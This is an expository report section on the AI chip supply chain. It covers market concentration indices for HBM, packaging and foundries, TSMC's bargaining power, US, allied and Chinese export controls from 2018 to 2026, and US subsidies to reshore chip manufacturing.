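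A package with more chips is more likely to fail, and each failure costs more. Suppose a package contains two processor chips and eight HBM stacks, and the plant attaches each one successfully 99% of the time. All ten attachments will succeed in about 90% of packages (0.99¹⁰). If the success rate drops to 97%, that share falls to about 74%. Each failure can waste good processors and memory as well as the packaging, so customers have a strong reason to stay with a plant that has already learned to reduce such failures.

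HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, also depends more on foundries. A base chip at the bottom of each stack connects the memory to the processor. Memory companies used to make this chip themselves with memory processes, but in HBM4 it is an advanced logic chip. SK hynix buys its HBM4 base chip from TSMC, so a customer that avoids TSMC's packaging might still depend on TSMC for part of its memory. Samsung can use its own foundry, and Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share* found that demand for these base chips was helping Samsung's 4-nanometre business.

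### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers has an HHI of 10 × 10², or 1,000.

If the three major HBM suppliers have 57%, 22% and 21% of the market, the index is:

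57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For HBM, that number is 2.4. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

Akimitsu calculated or collected these scores for the whole AI supply chain as of July 2026. The table shows the main scores and the number of equal suppliers each corresponds to.

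| Step | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue, used in place of computing capacity |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 | Market research |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Market research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | An estimate of TSMC's share |
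| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | US Geological Survey estimates by country |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML is the only maker |

Based on the second-quarter market shares of TSMC, Samsung, SMIC and UMC, the foundry business has a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 5,335, the same as a market with 1.9 suppliers of equal size. This figure covers all foundry work, so the index for advanced processors alone must be much higher.

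Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises towards the physical inputs. The figures in the table fit this, except for copper mining, which is even further from the finished AI model but has an index of only 1,206, lower than that of cloud services. Akimitsu gives no index for several other steps, including silicon wafers, where five firms share 90% of the market. The steps with the highest indices may therefore make the supply chain look more uniformly concentrated than it is.

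The numbers also vary in quality, and Akimitsu labels them as official counts, calculations, model estimates or substitute measures. The cloud score uses revenue from all cloud services, most of which have little to do with AI, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's finding that a few companies own most AI compute. The packaging score is the square of the largest supplier's 90% share. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers whose individual shares are unknown, but including them would add at most 100 points, even if a single rival held the other 10%.

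The gallium score is also hard to compare with most of the others because it is calculated by country and they are calculated by company. Counting by country can change a result considerably. Two of the three HBM suppliers are South Korean, and if SK hynix has 57% and Samsung 22%, the index by country of ownership is 79² + 21², or 6,682. A data centre company looking for a second supplier would care more about the index by company, while a government worried about a war in Korea would care more about the index by country.

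Cen and colleagues used counts of publicly reported relationships between organisations instead of market shares, and also found that compute and hardware were more concentrated than data or models. TSMC ranked furthest upstream of the organisations they compared, meaning that it mostly supplies others. But it had only 27 hardware ties to organisations outside its own cluster, while Nvidia had 165. A count of relationships understates the importance of a company that matters to almost everyone but deals directly with very few.

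### When a small input can stop production

Akimitsu argues that losing a cheap input does more harm than paying more for it. The argument rests on the input's cost share, θ = *px*/*C*, where *p* is the input's price, *x* is the amount used in each unit of the product and *C* is the product's total cost per unit. If the input's price rises by a small percentage, the product's cost rises by θ times that percentage.

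If a product costs $100 and contains $1 of some input, θ is 1%. If the manufacturer needs the same amount of the input whatever its price, doubling that price raises the product's cost by 1%, to $101, and a tenfold rise brings it to $109. But if the manufacturer cannot get the input or a substitute, it cannot make the product, even if it has everything else.

Gallium is an input of this kind in the chips that need it, but server racks are not. They make up about two-thirds of the cost of installing AI computing capacity, so doubling their price would raise the total by about 67%.

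A supplier whose product is a small share of its customers' costs can also charge more, since customers will accept a large price rise sooner than risk a halt. Stratechery similarly argues that even after TSMC's price rises, a chip costs little compared with the system around it, so few customers would risk a failed product to save on manufacturing. TSMC kept 58.7% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

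### Does concentration mean power?

Economists warn against inferring market power from a high concentration index alone. Akimitsu cites several, including Carl Shapiro, who argues that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers from worse ones. A large supplier may also have little power if new competitors can enter easily or if its buyers have strong bargaining power. High profits do not prove market power either, because they can come from low costs as well as high prices.

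TSMC won much of its market share by being better at manufacturing, but its power today is clearer from how customers respond to shortages. Demand for AI chips has exceeded TSMC's supply for years, and Samsung and Intel want the business, yet most leading chip designers have stayed with TSMC. Adapting a chip to another company's process takes years, and the resulting chip might be slower or arrive late.

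TSMC's bargaining in 2026 also suggests that it has real power. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, Terafab, and in October TSMC was discussing whether it could use the project's capacity. Wei said various arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to operate the factory. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain saw that month's earnings call as a sign that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

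TSMC's dependence on a few very large customers limits this power somewhat. Its ten largest accounted for 68% of revenue in 2022 and 76% in 2024, according to TechSoda's *TSMC's 2024 annual report*. In that report, TSMC put its largest customer, almost certainly Apple, at 22% of revenue in 2024. The next year Nvidia became the largest customer, at 19% of revenue, up from 12%, according to a Taiwan News article that user nl posted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. Losing either company would leave TSMC with a lot of idle equipment.

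Customers' leverage over TSMC depends on the market. During a shortage, a threat to leave has little effect because TSMC can sell the capacity to someone else. TSMC needs customers most when it decides how much capacity to add, because a new fab takes two to three years to build and costs the same whether or not the orders arrive. In January 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and had spent months questioning customers, and their customers, about it.

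TSMC had been cautious earlier too. Its capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just as the AI boom began, then rose by 37% to $41 billion in 2025. Stratechery argues that by building less, TSMC protected itself from a slump and left its customers to bear the consequences of any shortage. This gave TSMC considerable power, perhaps unintentionally, because its decision about its own financial risk limited how much computing capacity the world's richest companies could buy several years later.

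The index is also a poor guide to how TSMC and its suppliers depend on each other. ASML has the highest possible score, but it has so few customers that each one matters to it. It already sells High-NA, a more precise and much more expensive generation of EUV machines. Wei said TSMC would not use them in production until 2030, when he expected the technology to be mature and the cost to suit mass production. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, can therefore postpone buying the newest machines, even though it could not run its advanced fabs for long without ASML's parts and servicing.

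Design software has a much lower score of 2,030, but losing access to it could be just as serious because TSMC's customers use it to prepare their designs. The three main suppliers are American or have large American operations. Having three suppliers may protect customers from high prices, but it protects them much less from a supply cutoff if one government can stop all three from selling.

Gallium has almost the highest score in the table, yet China's position in it may be easier to challenge than TSMC's. Other countries already process ores containing gallium into alumina for aluminium, but most of their refineries do not recover the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore processing could yield five times the gallium the world now produces. New producers would not have to match decades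 of manufacturing experience, but they would need time to build the recovery equipment, so a sudden cut in supply could still do harm.

TSMC has no such alternative for its own most important inputs, and its expansion depends on other companies' factories. In October 2026 it expected chip supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and said manufacturing equipment was also short, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

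## Governments restrict exports of chips and minerals, 2018 to 2026

A government that can block the sale of a product has power over customers who cannot buy it elsewhere. From 2018 the United States used this power against Chinese technology companies, first by cutting off their supply of chips and later by restricting sales of the machines that make chips. China responded by limiting exports of metals that it refines for most of the world. Both governments relied mainly on export controls, which are rules that require a licence to sell listed goods or services abroad.

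### How trade dependence becomes power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how one country can use trade to put pressure on another. Suppose two countries trade $10 billion of goods a year with each other. If the smaller country's total trade is $20 billion and the larger one's is $1 trillion, this exchange is half of the smaller country's trade and 1% of the larger one's. Ending it would hurt both, but it would hurt the smaller country much more, so the larger one can demand concessions for continuing. The pressure also depends on how quickly the smaller country could find other buyers and suppliers. Hirschman was thinking of Nazi Germany, which had drawn much of south-eastern Europe's trade towards itself in the 1930s.

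Only a Dutch company makes EUV lithography machines, so China could be vulnerable to the Netherlands in a way that trade totals alone would not suggest. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) argues that many economic networks run through a few central points, and that a state with legal authority over one of them can use it in two ways. It can deny others access (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from whatever passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The United States has done both with international bank payments. Akimitsu notes that states use this power over the materials and machines behind AI through export licences rather than prices.

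### How American law covers chips made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues American export licences. Its rules cover American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts. For most sales to China, those parts must make up more than 25% of the product's value. A Japanese machine worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled American parts would normally fall below that limit.

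BIS can also use the foreign direct product rule, which applies even to goods with no American parts. It covers a foreign product if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software to make it, or if important equipment in the factory is a product of American technology. Almost every advanced chip meets this test, because designers use American software and fabs use American machines. BIS requires a licence only for the products, buyers and destinations it specifies.

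In April 2018, the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks, which showed the government how much harm a cutoff could do. President Trump then agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and other conditions.

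Huawei, a much larger Chinese telecoms company, was harder to cut off. In May 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. But Huawei designed many of its own chips, and TSMC could keep making them in Taiwan because they contained too little American content to require a licence. In 2020 BIS restricted this production by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although it was one of TSMC's largest customers. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand.

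### The rules of October 2022 and their revisions

On 7 October 2022 BIS went beyond restricting a single company, Huawei, and imposed controls on China as a whole, aimed at AI and the most advanced chips. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the controls stopped leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips. The rules also covered supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer.

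The controls also required US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips, even if everything they worked with was foreign. Some equipment companies withdrew their staff from Chinese plants within days.

BIS required an export licence for an AI chip only if the chip exceeded both of two limits, one on how fast it could calculate and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 could transfer 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, that transferred 400 but calculated just as fast. The later H800 was a similar version of the more powerful H100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the rule for relying so heavily on connection speed and for underestimating how much a developer could achieve with a larger number of less capable chips.

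In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit. It now judged chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The general limit was 4,800, which ruled out both the A800 and the H800. A second test covered smaller chips with high computing power for their size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP below 2,400 but fast memory that made it useful for running trained models.

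BIS revised the rules again in December 2024 to cover high-bandwidth memory. It had learned that listing one company did little if others could buy on its behalf, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that BIS also added another 140 organisations to the Entity List.

### Dutch and Japanese limits on equipment

Every advanced fab relies on American machines, but Dutch and Japanese companies also make equipment that China could use. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. China could still buy the previous generation, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print quite advanced chips.

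The United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in early 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Dutch government began requiring them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September. The United States revised its own rules in October 2023, partly to bring all three countries' rules into line, according to The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls*. The revision also applied American law to some older ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing those machines.

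The allies had reason to hesitate because China was a major customer for their toolmakers. But when the United States acted alone, foreign companies could take orders that American companies had to refuse. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) examined how toolmakers in other countries had used the American controls to win Chinese customers. It recommended fewer controls by the United States alone and more incentives for allies to join. BIS could use both threats and incentives. In December 2024 it widened the foreign direct product rule for equipment but exempted countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that had adopted similar controls.

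### Washington permits some sales to China, and Beijing limits them

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but it allowed them again in the summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and in December it said it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

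BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China, but it would now consider each application for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, qualified, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did not.

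Some of the conditions show that the government feared a shortage of chips for American customers. An exporter had to certify that its sales to China would not delay these customers' orders or use foundry capacity needed to fill them. It could ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it had supplied for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan went through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff. Exporters also had to list remote users of the chips who were based in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies were based there. This requirement is a small example of the panopticon effect, since the government used its control over sales to learn who would be using the chips.

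The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

By July, more Chinese companies had received US licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Beijing also wanted to approve each import. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

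By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said the company was no longer shipping them and did not explain why. Beijing's restrictions seem the most likely reason, because China was trying to reduce its dependence on American technology and Washington had already approved ten buyers.

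### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese AI company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in another country. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to the foreign sites of Chinese companies, a requirement that BIS restated in May 2026 guidance, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But if a Chinese customer used a Malaysian company's data centre over the internet, no chip went to a Chinese buyer. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the controls did not clearly cover computing power rented through the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS authority over such rentals.

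In November BIS used its existing powers to regulate the chips according to who would use them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies have needed a licence since 19 November to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that provide such computing power to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

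"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s at 15,800 each. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s, so a cluster of that size would have almost three times the limit. BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between buildings.

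The rule also applies when an owner changes customers, so a data centre that bought its chips to serve a local bank would need a licence before letting Chinese companies use more than the permitted amount. Operators that already served such customers above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk future export restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

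BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a risk that the chips would end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still supply their own data centres there without a licence if the sellers report the shipments. This gives American hyperscalers an advantage over local cloud companies, which have to wait for permission to buy the same hardware. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

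In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It said the rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing controls.

### Congress writes the limits into law

Because an administration can change licensing policy in a few weeks, some members of Congress want to put limits into law. In July 2026 they moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales, the MATCH Act would cover chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would help officials find out where exported chips end up.

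The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to put all three measures in the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. The next day, Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reported that the bill contained the controls on chips and equipment but exempted foreign companies' existing plants in China from the new equipment limits. Samsung and SK hynix make large amounts of ordinary memory there. Cutting off new equipment for these plants would have hurt two companies from South Korea, an American ally, and worsened the global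 memory shortage. The bill still had to pass both houses and get the president's signature.

### China's controls on metals

China's own export controls mostly apply to refined minerals. Akimitsu compared reserves with production and found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, control is least concentrated in reserves and most concentrated in refining. China's position therefore depends more on its refineries than on its mineral reserves.

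In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its limits on DUV machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Gallium is used in power and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Recorded exports of both fell to almost nothing that August while companies waited for permission, then partly recovered. Unlike the later measures, this one applied to every country. The licensing rule let Chinese officials learn who was buying the metals and for what use, and let them delay deliveries without announcing a ban.

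On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States expanded its Entity List, China tightened its export controls through Announcement No. 46. The announcement banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. It also in principle ended exports to the United States of dual-use products involving gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds, and imposed stricter checks on graphite. China also warned companies in other countries not to pass the goods on to American buyers.

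Rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements, gave China stronger leverage. Several are used in magnets that keep their strength at high temperatures. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium. Within two months, magnet shortages had stopped some car production in the United States and Europe.

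In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over products made abroad, as the United States had done with the foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A $1 million machine would reach that limit with $1,000 of Chinese rare earths, while the usual American limit would be $250,000 of American parts. Chinese officials would review sales case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips or chipmaking equipment.

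President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and President Xi agreed a truce when they met at the end of October. China suspended the October controls for a year and later did the same with its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. The US government suspended a new rule extending Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies.

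In November 2026 China extended both suspensions by only two months while negotiations on a broader trade deal continued, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The table shows which controls remained in December. The dates for the 2024 ban come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the clause on military users was still in force.

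| Chinese measure | What it covers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, to all countries | Licences required |
| December 2024, military clause | Dual-use goods for American military users or purposes | In force |
| December 2024, materials clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
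| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | Licences required |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, related technology and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Short extensions maintain the threat during negotiations, but the remaining licence requirements may matter more. China can still use them to delay shipments of dysprosium and terbium to any buyer, even during a reported truce.

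### What the controls have done to Chinese chips and models

The equipment controls have held back China's most advanced production, though less than their designers hoped. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes a company telling investors that its operations had stalled because it could not get "bottleneck equipment". But in September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the processor without EUV by exposing the finest layers repeatedly on DUV machines.

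Yield and volume are better tests than whether SMIC can make such a chip at all. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, twice the share of a year earlier, and that Huawei planned to make about 400,000 AI chips that year. In June the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make 200,000 at most. Both numbers came from people with limited access to the plants, and BIS had a reason to present its controls as effective. Even the higher number was well below the roughly one million H20s that analysts thought Nvidia had sold to China in 2024. Huawei's output has probably risen since.

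Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2025 it introduced a system that connects 384 of its processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system could do nearly twice as much computing as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but used almost four times as much electricity. China can build power stations faster than most countries, so it may accept the higher electricity use. It has less control over how many good chips its fabs can produce. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which its companies had only begun to make.

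Chinese AI models have done better than Chinese chips. The strongest models in late 2026 were American, but Moonshot, a Beijing company, had the leading open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), according to an independent index cited in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). American controls have not stopped Chinese developers from building models within months of the best.

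Chinese developers may still need American chips, because many of them trained on Nvidia hardware that they had bought under earlier rules or rented abroad. The founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. The article, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, suggests that the remote-access rule could affect Chinese models more than some of the controls on physical exports. Moonshot's forecast could be too pessimistic if the company finds more efficient methods or more domestic chips than it expects. Smuggling has also weakened both American and Chinese export controls.

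### What American companies lost

China once accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Licensed sales a year later only partly reversed this. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter.

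But that revenue was 110% higher than a year before. As long as TSMC could not make enough advanced chips for everyone, Nvidia could sell much of what it did not sell in China to customers elsewhere. The controls therefore cost it less than its lost market share suggests. Losing Chinese customers would matter more in a slump, when Nvidia would need more buyers and those in China might already have adapted their software to Huawei's chips. The controls have hurt equipment makers more, because Chinese fabs were among their largest customers and foreign competitors could take some of the orders.

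### Do controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is essential to the most capable AI, and that the United States should not sell a rival the means to catch up. In comments collected by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), one expert called an American edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" to leading in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling China the H200 gives it more high-end chips than it could otherwise get and so helps it build better models.

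Critics argue that the controls will push China to make its own chips sooner. Before the controls, Chinese companies often preferred foreign chips and tools even when their government wanted them to buy local ones. The controls removed that choice and gave domestic suppliers customers, income and experience, which had also helped TSMC catch up. If Chinese chips become good enough, American companies will have lost sales and Washington will no longer be able to use access to chips as leverage. Rhodium Group described the October 2023 rules as a bet that American innovation would stay ahead of China's efforts to replace foreign technology.

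The H200 sales gave some indication of what China would do if the United States relaxed its controls. Beijing admitted a limited number of the chips while companies short of computing power waited, and it protected the market for domestic chips. James wrote in August that domestic chips had already taken most of that market. This is some evidence against the view that sales keep China dependent. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing's response only shows how much damage the earlier controls had done, since a government that has seen Huawei cut off will not trust a new licence. They may well be right, but Washington cannot undo that experience. China had also been funding its own chip industry on a large scale since 2014, so it would probably have tried to replace foreign chips even without the controls, though more slowly.

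The case for restricting chipmaking equipment is stronger than the case for restricting any particular chip. A fab can use a lithography machine for decades, and China has no domestic replacement for the best ones, while an accelerator is outdated within a few years. Chip controls still have a more immediate effect on how many models Chinese companies can train, which matters a great deal if the next few years of AI development are decisive. If progress is slower, China has more time to build replacements, and the drawbacks of the controls grow.

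China also risks losing customers when it restricts mineral exports. After China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, recycled more and redesigned products. Over the following decade or so, Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, though China still supplied most of them.

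## Subsidies and tariffs to bring chip factories home, 2018 to 2026

A country that can block a rival's access to chips may still depend on foreign factories for its own. In 2018 the United States began raising tariffs on Chinese electronics, and from 2022 it also paid companies to build chip factories at home. Japan, the European Union and China subsidised chipmakers too. Moving production back to the home country, or building it there with public support, is called reshoring. The main American example is in Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC plans to invest $265 billion.

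### Shortages, war and jobs

The United States made 37% of the world's chips in 1990 and 10% in 2022, according to *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Other countries had built factories faster, and few politicians treated the decline as urgent until chips ran short during the pandemic.

In early 2020 carmakers expected a slump and cancelled chip orders. Foundries gave that capacity to makers of computers and phones, and when car sales recovered, the carmakers could not get it back. The US Commerce Department found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Car plants stopped production for lack of parts that cost a few dollars, and some shortages lasted into 2023.

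The shortage helped win support for chip subsidies. Most of the American money later went to leading-edge fabs, but the shortage was a weak argument for them because the scarcest chips were mostly older types. Making chips at home would not have guaranteed supply either. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to several chip plants in Austin, Texas, and they took weeks to recover.

The risk of war over Taiwan is a better reason to build leading-edge fabs elsewhere. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's yearly output.

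Politicians also promised jobs. The chip industry expected to add about 115,000 American jobs between 2023 and 2030, but ITIF reports that 67,000 of them could go unfilled because too few people are training as technicians, engineers and computer scientists. Most of these jobs differ from the assembly work that moved overseas in the 1960s.

### What would self-sufficiency cost?

In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that if every major region made all the chips it used, the world would need an extra $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion of upfront investment and chips would cost 35% to 65% more. The association's members sold chips worldwide and were asking Congress for about $50 billion, so they had an interest in making full self-sufficiency look unaffordable and a smaller programme look like good value.

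The estimate is also out of date because it predates the AI boom. TSMC's planned spending in Arizona alone equals more than a fifth of the higher investment figure, and it will not make even one country self-sufficient.

Later estimates mostly cover partial reshoring. ITIF cites a forecast that the United States could reach 14% of world chip production by 2032, and nearly 30% for the most advanced chips, if companies made all the investments they had announced. The forecast predates TSMC's latest pledge, so the advanced share could be higher, but companies often delay or cancel such plans.

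### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

Some Taiwanese worry that moving fabs abroad will make the island less safe. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. The idea is that China would damage its own electronics industry by attacking Taiwan, and that the United States has more reason to defend a place that makes chips it cannot replace. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in 2021.

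The argument that dependence on TSMC deters China from invading Taiwan has become less convincing. China's claim to Taiwan is political and much older than TSMC, so its leaders might accept a large economic loss. American export controls have cut many Chinese companies off from TSMC's best processes, so a war that stopped the fabs could now hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. China would probably gain little by capturing the fabs, since they need foreign machines, parts and software, but that removes only one possible motive for an invasion.

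The part about American help is more plausible, though the United States was arming Taiwan long before TSMC opened in 1987. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the opposite argument, saying that the United States could not protect Taiwan if it had to get nearly all its advanced chips from there. Taiwan rejected his proposal that each side make half of the chips America needed.

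In January 2026 Lutnick set a goal of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip production capacity to the United States, according to Regfollower, a tax and regulation news service. Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, called this impossible. Taiwan's government can slow the move because it reviews large investments abroad. So far it has let TSMC expand, and in mid-2026 it approved the company's investment of another $20 billion in a fab and a packaging plant, as Han (2026) reports in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*.

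There is no good way to test the "silicon shield", the idea that dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island, because nobody knows what China would have done without that dependence. But if the idea is right, the same dependence also gives every customer a reason to rely on Taiwan less.

### Paying companies to build

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing, additional money for research, and a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spent on a chip plant. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. As passed, the law limits the credit to projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

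In 2020 Boston Consulting Group estimated that building an American fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more than doing so in Taiwan or South Korea. For example, if the ten-year total were $39 billion in the United States and $30 billion in Taiwan, the gap would be $9 billion. If $20 billion of the American total were spent on the building and its machines, a 25% tax credit on that spending would cover $5 billion of the gap. A 35% credit would cover $7 billion, leaving $2 billion for a grant to cover.

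The largest grants went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). Recipients had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, so the subsidies also supported the export controls.

The grants were probably not the deciding factor in TSMC's later investments. Its $6.6 billion in grants is only 2.5% of what it now plans to spend, and the company has since promised another $200 billion without new grants. The tax credit is worth much more than the grants. TSMC also had a strong commercial reason to expand, because it could not make enough AI chips for its American customers.

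Intel was losing money on its factories and had postponed a large project in Ohio to at least 2030. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the company in return for $8.9 billion. Most of this was grant money that Intel had already won but not yet received, and the rest came from a defence programme. The government has no seat on the board, but it can buy another 5% at a low price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories.

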